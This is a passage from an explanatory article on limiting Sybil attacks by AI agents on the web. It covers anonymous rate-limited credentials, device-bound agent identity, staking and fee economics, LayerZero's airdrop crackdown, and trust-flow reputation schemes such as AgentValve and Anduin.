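Suppose the limit is 100 uses an hour and Maria's agent searches a ticket site. Its first 100 searches use the numbers 0 to 99 and produce 100 different tags. It can't use 100 for the next search because it can't prove that this number is within the limit. If it reuses 37, it produces the same tag as before, and the site refuses the request. The repeated tag shows that both requests came from the same credential, but not whose credential it is.

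A second site has a different context, so the agent gets another 100 uses there, and their tags have no visible connection to the first 100. The limit therefore applies to each site separately, and Maria's agent could make 5,000 requests an hour across 50 sites.

As long as the agent stays within the limit, neither the issuer nor the site can link its visits through the credential, although other information, such as a delivery address, may still identify the user. The site also can't count its visitors. If the limit is 100 requests an hour and the site receives 5,000 valid requests in that time, anywhere from 50 to 5,000 credentials could have produced them. For a vote, the site would have to set the limit to one.

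Cloudflare measured how much computation this requires of servers. The table compares ARC with two existing kinds of single-use token (Blind RSA and VOPRF) and with Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a related design.

| Scheme | Issuing 1,000 uses | Checking 1,000 uses | Total server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |
| VOPRF | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
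| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

ARC credentials take very little time to issue, but VOPRF tokens take less time overall. ARC's main advantage is that one credential works at many sites without linking its uses across them. Issuing the whole credential also takes only 672 bytes of data, compared with about 500 kilobytes for 1,000 Blind RSA tokens.

### The issuer has to count

The limit of 100 applies to each credential, so it limits people only if each person has only one. The ticket site therefore depends on the issuer, and on the AI platform that vouches for its users, to solve the Sybil problem.

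Suppose the platform gives a credential to every account that passes a phone check. An attacker who opens 1,000 accounts can make 100,000 requests an hour at every participating site. The phone checks cost $260 at the average American price. Although the mathematics works as intended, each site receives valid requests that it can't connect with one another.

The platform could also cheat by inventing 10,000 users for its own crawler, which would allow a million requests an hour at each site. Cloudflare expects platforms to enforce the limits because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that obtained too many tokens. This gives a large company with a reputation to lose a real incentive to comply, but it depends on someone noticing the abuse.

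Mozilla (2026) proposes Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a design that lets many organisations vouch for users. An "Anchor", such as a VPN service or an email provider, gives its customers anonymous endorsements. A "Moderator", often the website itself, accepts an endorsement and gives the visitor a credential with an adjustable limit. An agent can carry its user's credential, or its operator can act as an Anchor and vouch for it.

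The Moderator learns that an endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one. This protects visitors, since an endorsement from a clinic's website could reveal that someone is a patient there. But the Moderator must then give newcomers the same initial limit whichever Anchor they used, and Mozilla accepts that this limit has to suit the weakest Anchor. An attacker will go to the Anchor with the cheapest accounts, just as buyers of phone verifications choose the cheapest country. Someone with endorsements from ten honest Anchors could probably also obtain ten credentials.

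Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports to calculate how much abuse comes through each Anchor, without revealing which Anchor any visitor used. This could identify a bad Anchor after enough abuse, but it won't help against a determined buyer of ordinary accounts. Given the Cambridge prices, Mozilla is too optimistic to call email addresses and phone numbers "naturally scarce".

### Changing the limit, and why work on ARC stopped

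A site can't withdraw an ARC credential after it detects an attack, so the holder can use whatever remains of the limit. ACT handles this better because the site can refuse to return a new credential after any request. If it does return one, the new credential contains an updated hidden balance.

A site might give each agent 100 credits and deduct one for a search and 20 for a failed login. Five failed logins would use up the balance. The site can make these deductions without seeing the balance or linking the requests to each other.

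ACT also allows only one request at a time for each credential, which Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* lists as an advantage. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents might all have sent free emails before AgentLair updated its count. With a shared ACT credential, they would have to take turns. The delay would annoy an honest owner whose agents work in parallel. Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the design as a way to limit AI agents.

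Cloudflare had planned to combine the two, using a single-use ARC credential to admit an agent and ACT to control it afterwards. But the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that would keep users unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026).

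An attacker could record visits now and link them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, thinks one could exist as early as 2029. Blind RSA does not have this weakness, because no amount of computing would reveal who received an old token, although a quantum computer could forge tokens. Sites could deal with forgery by switching to a new scheme in time, but switching would not make recorded visits private again.

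### One identity per device

Another way to make credentials scarce is to tie each one to a physical device. Apple has done this since 2022 with Private Access Tokens, which give each device a limited supply of anonymous tokens. Mozilla credits Apple with showing that such limits work, but objects that they give hardware manufacturers control over who can use the web.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a permanent identifier for each agent instead. Drake's proposal is an individual's draft that anyone could have submitted, with no formal standing at the IETF, and it is not a standard. Its earlier versions claimed that N identities need N physical devices. Version 05, from October 2026, limits the claim to the upper two of five tiers:

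| Tier | What holds the key | Does each identity need its own physical unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's security chip (TPM) | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area inside a processor | No such claim |
| Virtual | A security chip simulated by a cloud provider | No such claim |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

For the upper tiers, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip or token. A central registry then stores its fingerprint and refuses to enrol the same chip or token under a second identity. The fingerprint stays on record after the owner retires the device, so a whitewasher needs new hardware for each new identity. An honest person who buys a second-hand computer might also need new hardware if the previous owner had enrolled it.

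Whether this deters an attacker depends on the price of the hardware and the number of services where it can be used. Suppose a suitable security token costs $50. A thousand identities then cost $50,000, compared with $260 for phone checks, and an attacker who wants $5 of free credit from each loses $45,000. But the attacker can use the same token at every service that accepts the registry. If eleven services each give $5 of credit, each token earns $55, a profit of $5.

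In the earlier vote on a $10,000 grant, the applicant needed 201 Sybils. At $50 each, they would cost $10,050, slightly more than the grant. Buying them would pay off over two such votes, because the applicant could reuse the tokens. Each Sybil may also cost less than a whole device, since manufacturers sell some security chips on small boards that plug into a computer.

Device farms could reduce the price further. Sellers of phone verifications could spread the cost of tokens over many customers, as they do with SIM cards. A company with 10,000 office computers could enrol them all without buying anything, which is another case of Douceur's problem of unequal resources. People could also rent out the unused chips in their computers, as members of Idena rented out their accounts.

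An attacker can avoid buying hardware by using virtual chips, which cloud providers create in software. The attacker could rent a virtual machine briefly, enrol its chip, and repeat the process on another. Drake acknowledges that the provider or the holder can often create another key, and that the fingerprint at these tiers shows only that a key is different. A site that wants to count devices would have to refuse the lower three tiers, which would also exclude honest agents that run in the cloud and have no physical token.

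Version 05 is therefore more credible than the broader claim. A site that trusts an upper-tier identity still relies on the manufacturer not to certify nonexistent chips and on the registrar to check properly. It also relies on there being only one registry, because a device could otherwise get an identity from each.

A device count also doesn't measure the number of people or agents, because someone with five tokens can have five identities and 1,000 agents can share one identity. Drake's rules keep the operator's contact details out of the registry's records, so the registry doesn't identify anyone to sue.

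### The IETF after November 2026

IETF participants have argued about the purpose of Web Bot Auth since the group's early meetings. At a meeting in November 2025, several asked what problem it solved, and one, Kevin O'Connor, expected it to do more harm than good (IETF 2025, minutes). The chairs postponed the detailed proposals to discuss the question.

Eric Rescorla, one of the critics, later helped write an alternative in which agents stay anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) aims to let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. The April version (*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, 2026) used ARC and conceded that sites could not keep lists of approved or banned agents, or audit a particular bot's actions. The IETF (2026) agenda for 22 July, the day the Privacy Pass group gave up ARC, gave the signed and anonymous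 proposals 40 minutes each.

The Web Bot Auth group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, but in September it was still publishing a working draft. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) was a draft for ACT, and Mozilla was promising specifications for PACT.

Several groups discussed agent identity at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two of these groups, one working on login permissions and the other on the identity of running software. Participants discussed whether an identifier should refer to a program or to one running copy of it. A separate exploratory session dealt with tracing delegated actions. If an agent starts a sub-agent,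 it isn't settled what a website needs to know about either.

### Recognising an agent and letting it in

A shop should sometimes refuse a request even if it carries an AI company's valid signature. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents will let a site identify who is calling, but not determine whether to let them in. Flanagan makes a similar point and adds that, conversely, a site can sometimes verify that an agent has permission without knowing who granted it.

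Meunier and Major agree that a signature does not show whether an agent is honest or authorised, and leave those decisions to the site. They reply that a lasting identifier lets a site link an operator to its past behaviour. That helps with a search crawler that returns every day, but when an agent makes a single expensive purchase, the site also needs evidence of what the customer allowed, such as a signed delegation from a named person.

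As Loosemore pointed out, an agent that doesn't identify itself can pass for the customer. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. Sites may still treat unsigned visitors as suspicious. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defends automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* because it powers tools for finding, preserving and analysing public information. A small archive that can't manage keys would lose access to sites that turned away unsigned software.

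Mozilla proposes applying limits to every visitor, so that a site doesn't have to detect agents. An undeclared agent would then get no more access than a person. This works only if the issuer can keep one attacker from collecting thousands of credentials.

Flanagan worries most about the privacy of the people using the agents. A record of visits to airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip. Their instructions to their agent might also reveal a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview they want to hide from their employer. If several services can recognise the same agent, they could combine their information about its user.

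The Web Bot Auth draft advises operators to use keys that represent a company or a service, not an individual. When a large AI company signs requests, one user's requests are hidden among those of its other users. But when someone runs a personal agent from their own domain, every signed request points to that one person.

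## Deposits, fees and AgentValve's limits on trust

A website can charge for requests, or ask for a deposit, without knowing who sends them. Someone who runs a personal agent stays anonymous, while an operator with 1,000 identities pays 1,000 times as much as someone with one.

A fee is not refunded, but a deposit, or stake, is returned unless someone proves misconduct. An agent that makes 10,000 requests at one cent each costs its owner $100, however well it behaves. If the site instead holds a $100 stake for a year, and the owner could have earned 5% on the money elsewhere, an honest owner loses only $5.

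Fees suit overuse, because a search costs the website the same whoever asks for it, and nobody has to judge the request. Honest users shouldn't have to pay for fraud, so a stake that is forfeited only for fraud suits that problem better, but someone has to judge whether fraud occurred.

### How large a stake has to be

Let G be what someone gains from a fraud, S the stake, and p the chance that the site catches the fraud and takes the stake. The expected profit is G − pS, so fraud does not pay if

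pS > G.

If a fake listing earns $50 and the site catches one in ten, the stake must be more than $50 ÷ 0.1 = $500. If the site catches half, the stake must be more than $100. The threshold is lower if the site also takes back the $50 from the people it catches. With one in ten caught, cheaters then keep $45 per listing on average, so the stake must be more than $45 ÷ 0.1 = $450.

The $500 figure also holds for someone who keeps cheating until the site catches them, because that takes ten frauds on average, which earn $500. But it is too low for someone who cheats 20 customers at once and gains $1,000. Even if the site has a separate 10% chance of catching each fraud, it will miss all of them 12% of the time, so the expected loss on a $501 stake is about $440. The stake has to cover everything its holder can gain before the site reacts, or the site has to limit how much business one stake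 can back at a time.

The same problem arises on blockchains that allow restaking, where one stake backs several services. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, uses a model in which an attack pays if the combined profit from the services exceeds the stake the attackers lose. A $500 stake is enough to protect one service worth $200 to an attacker, but not three, which are worth $600 together.

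### When splitting a stake pays

Some systems give participants more influence if they stake more. If influence is proportional to stake, $100 carries the same total influence whether one identity stakes it or a hundred identities split it, so creating Sybils gains nothing. But someone who stakes $10,000 then has 100 times as much influence as someone who stakes $100.

Taking the square root of each stake reduces that advantage to ten times, but it rewards Sybils. An identity with $100 has √100 = 10 units of influence, while 100 identities with $1 each have 100 × √1 = 100 units. In general, a total stake of S divided equally among N identities has an influence of

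N × √(S/N) = √(N × S),

which keeps growing as N grows. Idena's rule was much closer to proportional, so it rewarded splitting far less.

Charging a fee for each identity limits the gain from splitting a stake. At $1 per identity, an attacker with $100 gets the most influence, 50 units, by creating 50 identities and staking $1 in each. An honest person who pays one fee and stakes the other $99 gets just under 10 units. The attacker still has about five times as much influence, so a square-root rule also needs a way to count people, such as World ID.

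Some rules give participants no reason to split into several identities, even though the rules treat everyone alike. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives the example of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who adds a second identity can only push up the price they pay. Rules for sharing costs are often less robust to splitting.

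Splitting can also reduce a penalty. Suppose an attack on a service requires 150 coins of stake and the attacker has 200. The table applies three penalty rules that Chitra and colleagues discuss:

| Penalty rule | Loss with one identity | Loss after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Take the whole stake of every attacking identity | 200 | 150 |
| Subtract the surplus from each attacking identity's loss | 150 | 100 |
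| Take the same percentage from every attacking identity | 150 | 150 |

Under the first rule, the attacker puts 50 coins in an identity that stays out of the attack. Under the second, two identities attack with 100 coins each. The full 50-coin surplus is subtracted from each identity's penalty, so each loses only 50. The third rule works here but not in every network. Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule can prevent both kinds of splitting.

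### Who can afford a stake, and who judges

A company can easily afford a $500 stake, but many individuals don't have $500 to set aside, even if they will get it back. A company may also struggle if it has 1,000 agents and each needs a separate stake.

Stakes also fit badly with very small payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of one cent across 66 million x402 payments. A stake of just over ten cents would deter a one-cent fraud with a 10% chance of detection. But the average transaction fee was 1.7 cents, so depositing and withdrawing the stake would cost 3.4 cents, over three times the value of the purchase. Staking therefore makes sense only for a seller who expects to make many sales. Hiring an outside evaluator to settle disputes can cost even more, since some charge a minimum of $1.

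Software can prove some kinds of misconduct without a judge. If an agent signs two messages that sell the same concert seat to different buyers, the signatures prove the misconduct. But the quality of a translation is a matter of opinion, and a judge will sometimes be wrong. If an honest translator has a 1% chance per job of wrongly losing a $500 stake, the average loss is $5 per job. A translator who earns $3 per job would leave. A site that catches few frauds can compensate by requiring a larger stake, but this makes its mistakes more expensive for honest people.

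It also matters who receives lost stakes, because a judge or accuser who gets a share has a reason to favor guilty verdicts.

### LayerZero's giveaway

LayerZero, a protocol that carries messages between blockchains, faced these problems in 2024 when it gave tokens to its past users, a giveaway known as an airdrop. Airdrops reward addresses, so people who expect one have a reason to create more addresses.

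Almost 6 million addresses had used LayerZero by 3 May, when Mitch (2024) announced its rules in *Addressing Sybil Activity*. The announcement described people with hundreds or thousands of addresses and others who sent one cent back and forth between blockchains just to have used them.

Anyone who reported their own Sybils within 14 days could keep 15% of the tokens those addresses would have received. Sybils that LayerZero identified later would get nothing. Reporting was therefore the better choice only for people who thought their chance of being detected was above 85%. By 13 May, owners had reported about 100,000 addresses, according to the news site ForkLog. That is about a tenth of the roughly one million that LayerZero eventually treated as Sybils, which suggests that most owners expected to avoid detection. Some may also have reported in the last four days, or not have considered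 themselves Sybils.

LayerZero initially suspected about two million addresses. It used the self-reports to refine its criteria and published a list of 803,093, according to Invezz's *LayerZero flags over 800k sybil addresses in airdrop farming crackdown* (2024). It then offered outsiders 10% of the tokens allocated to any further Sybils they found.

This gave people a reason to accuse others, so LayerZero's bounty rules, *sybil report*, required evidence that one person or organisation controlled the addresses, and a method with a low risk of flagging real users. Each report had to cover at least 20 addresses. ForkLog reported that LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours. People could object to a report, and Coinlive's *LayerZero witch hunt concludes how to appeal if wrongly reported* says that mistaken reports would eventually be removed. The LayerZero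 Foundation had the final say.

About 1.28 million addresses qualified for tokens. Qureshi's *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible For Airdrop* reports that LayerZero's head, Bryan Pellegrino, put the number of Sybils at roughly one million and said almost 10 million tokens would go to other users instead. At the token's opening price of around $4, an average Sybil would have received about ten tokens worth $40, far more than it costs to send one cent between blockchains a few times.

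Use of the LayerZero protocol also fell after it recorded which users would qualify for tokens. The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024) reports that LayerZero carried 348,000 messages on the day before that record was taken, and as few as 31,000 a day by mid-June. The Block attributes the fall to Sybils leaving, although ordinary users who hoped for tokens also had less reason to stay.

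These figures are good evidence that people create addresses when the reward exceeds the cost, but weaker evidence of how many Sybils there were. LayerZero dropped more than half of its first two million suspects when it changed its criteria, and the totals don't show how many real users it excluded by mistake.

LayerZero also required people to donate ten cents for each token they claimed. This could not discourage Sybils, because claiming 2,500 tokens cost $250 whether someone used one address or 100.

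### Reputation rules that can resist Sybils

LayerZero had to decide which addresses were Sybils. A system can avoid that decision by limiting how much trust a group of identities can gain, regardless of the group's size.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which reputation rules make this possible. They call a rule symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings or dealings, not on which participant is which. Counting good ratings is symmetric, and so is any average of the ratings on ERC-8004. They proved that no symmetric rule can resist Sybils, but some asymmetric rules can.

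The reason is that an attacker can copy the real agents' pattern of ratings. Suppose a market has 50 agents, and the best one has good ratings from 30 of the others. An attacker creates 50 Sybils and has them rate one another in exactly the same pattern. The two groups' ratings are then identical, so a symmetric rule must give the best Sybil the same score as the best real agent.

An asymmetric rule measures trust from a starting point, such as the buyer. The copied group then looks different because the buyer has no links to it. One such rule treats each link as a pipe with a limited capacity and calculates the most trust that could flow from the buyer to the seller. If a buyer trusts a friend up to $10 and the friend trusts a seller up to $4, the seller's score is 4. An attacker can build pipes of any size among the Sybils, but their scores are limited by the pipes leading into the group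 from outside.

Cheng and Friedman asked whether an attacker could use Sybils to get a higher score or overtake a competitor. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out that an attacker might settle for many moderate scores. Under the flow rule, 100 Sybils behind one link of 10 can each have a score of 10. If buyers spend up to each seller's score, the attacker can collect 1,000. To prevent this, a scoring rule has to divide the 10 among the Sybils.

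Trust networks are also vulnerable, because honest people may trust the wrong agents. Earlier defences such as SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest participants have many links to one another and few to Sybils, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). Attackers can defeat some of these methods at the edges of a network, where honest people have few links.

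### How AgentValve limits payments

AgentValve makes Sybils share a limit by reserving trust during each payment. Each link in its network records how much one agent trusts another, measured in the payment currency. A smart contract allows a payment only if the links between buyer and seller have enough capacity left.

Suppose Maria's agent wants to buy a $5 translation from an agent it has never used. Maria's agent trusts a research agent up to $12, and the research agent trusts the translator up to $8.

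1. A separate program finds this route through the network.
2. The contract checks that both links can carry $5. It sends the money to the translator and reserves $5 of capacity on each link, which leaves $7 and $3 for other payments.
3. Maria's agent reports on the work. If it was good, the contract releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of $5 from Maria's agent to the translator. If it was bad, the $5 of capacity on each link is gone for good. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, releases the capacity but adds nothing.

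The translator keeps the money even if the work was bad. AgentValve does not compensate Maria, but it reduces how much the translator can take from the next buyer.

*AgentValve* illustrates the limit with honest agents connected to an attacker's group by two links, each with a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest agent to the group must cross one of them. Once payments worth 20 have reserved the full capacity of both links, the contract blocks further payments until buyers report on the earlier ones. The attacker can create 10,000 Sybils and give them links of 1,000 to one another, but honest agents still have at most 20 at risk. If a market instead let buyers risk 20 on each well-rated seller, the attacker could use the same Sybils to take 200,000.

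An attacker can also pose as a buyer and give honest sellers bad reports to use up their capacity. To get a link into the honest part of the network, the attacker must first pay an honest seller and give a good report. The contract also limits the length of a route. With a limit of six links, for example, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest agents. The attack may cost less than this suggests, because a seller could refund the payment without removing the link it created.

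Attackers can also do damage without a bad report. They can repeatedly reserve capacity with a payment and let the deadline pass, which blocks honest buyers from using the same route.

### Buying a way in

A new seller has no links, so nobody can pay it. AgentValve deals with this through "TrustRoots", agents that the network trusts from the start. A seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives a link of equal capacity from a TrustRoot, as long as the TrustRoot's budget allows it. A new buyer can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without a fee.

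An attacker gains nothing here by splitting money among Sybils. Paying $20 gets them $20 of capacity, whether they spend it on one Sybil or spend 20 cents on each of 100. If a buyer reports the fraud, the attacker has paid $20 to steal $20.

Honest newcomers bear this burden too. A translator who wants to accept a $500 job has to either pay $500 for the capacity or build it up through smaller jobs. This is another form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe.

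The TrustRoots bring back some of the central authority that Douceur considered necessary. Someone has to choose them when the system starts, and the proofs assume that they are honest. An attacker who controlled one could give capacity to Sybils for free.

The limit of 20 also applies only to what honest agents have at risk at any one time. If a seller provides fake medical research and its buyers can't tell, the deadline passes and the capacity returns. With a one-week deadline, the seller could take $20 every week, or $1,040 in a year. An attacker could also do honest work for months to earn more capacity, then cheat all the buyers at once. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice a fraud, but ties up capacity that honest sellers need.

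### What the tests of AgentValve showed

The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybils behind each. The amount at risk stayed the same under AgentValve, but it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two simpler rules based on the number or value of good reports. A synthetic network gave the same result.

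This shows that the software follows its rules, but it could hardly have turned out otherwise. The researchers kept the links into each hostile area fixed, so the Sybils could not gain new links by winning over honest customers. The Ethereum network was also reconstructed from payments, and its members had never agreed to trust anyone.

A more informative test measured how often AgentValve would refuse honest buyers. In the Ethereum network, the links could not carry 44 of 100 sample payments by any route. The contract accepted 50 of the 100 when routes could have up to ten links, but only 13 when it was limited to a single path of at most two links. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it accepted all 100 under the looser limits. AgentValve may therefore work well in a busy market but turn away many honest customers while the market is small.

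Each payment also costs more than an ordinary transfer. When the buyer already has a direct link to the seller, which is the common case, a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. A good report adds one to eight cents. These costs are reasonable for a $50 purchase, but not for the one-cent payments typical of x402. Longer routes cost more, and one with eight separate paths of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36.

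### Using payments that already exist

AgentValve works only for people who adopt it. Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin to rank sellers using payments agents have already made, so that nobody has to pay a deposit or leave a report.

Anduin starts from the sellers a buyer has paid before. It finds other buyers who have paid them, then ranks the other sellers those buyers use. Each recommendation is limited by how much the recommender has spent with the sellers the buyer knows, because a simple count of recommenders would be easy to manipulate. For example, 100 Sybils could each pay a known seller one cent and then appear to recommend the attacker's shop. With the limit, the shop's score can't exceed the $1 they spent with known sellers, however much they also pay the shop. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the known sellers.

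Ramji and colleagues tested several ranking rules on 813 buyers who later tried an established seller that was new to them. The table shows how often each rule ranked that seller first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

| What the rule measures | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
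| Similar buyers' spending at the shop | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's preferred flow rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin's rule was about as accurate as counting similar buyers, but reaching first place cost an attacker 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, so the attack could still be profitable if first place brought in more than $8,259. An attacker could also concentrate on the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, and reach first place with that buyer for $291. The true cost may be even lower, because the attacker receives real services from the honest sellers and may be able to use or resell them.

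The accuracy figures measure how well a rule predicts what people buy, which is only indirect evidence of quality. The records for those 90 days included 136,646 buyers, but most bought nothing more in the following month, so the figures come from a small and unusual group. A buyer without past payments gets no ranking from Anduin, and a new seller has no score until a similar buyer pays it.

### Votes and head counts

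Neither system can determine how many people control a set of identities. Under AgentValve, 10,000 Sybils could take at most $20 in total from honest buyers, but a poll that gave each identity a vote would still count 10,000 votes.

SumUp, an earlier system that *AgentValve* cites, applies the same idea to voting by limiting how many votes can pass through each link of trust. This reduces the influence of Sybils, but it might also exclude the vote of an honest person who has too few links.
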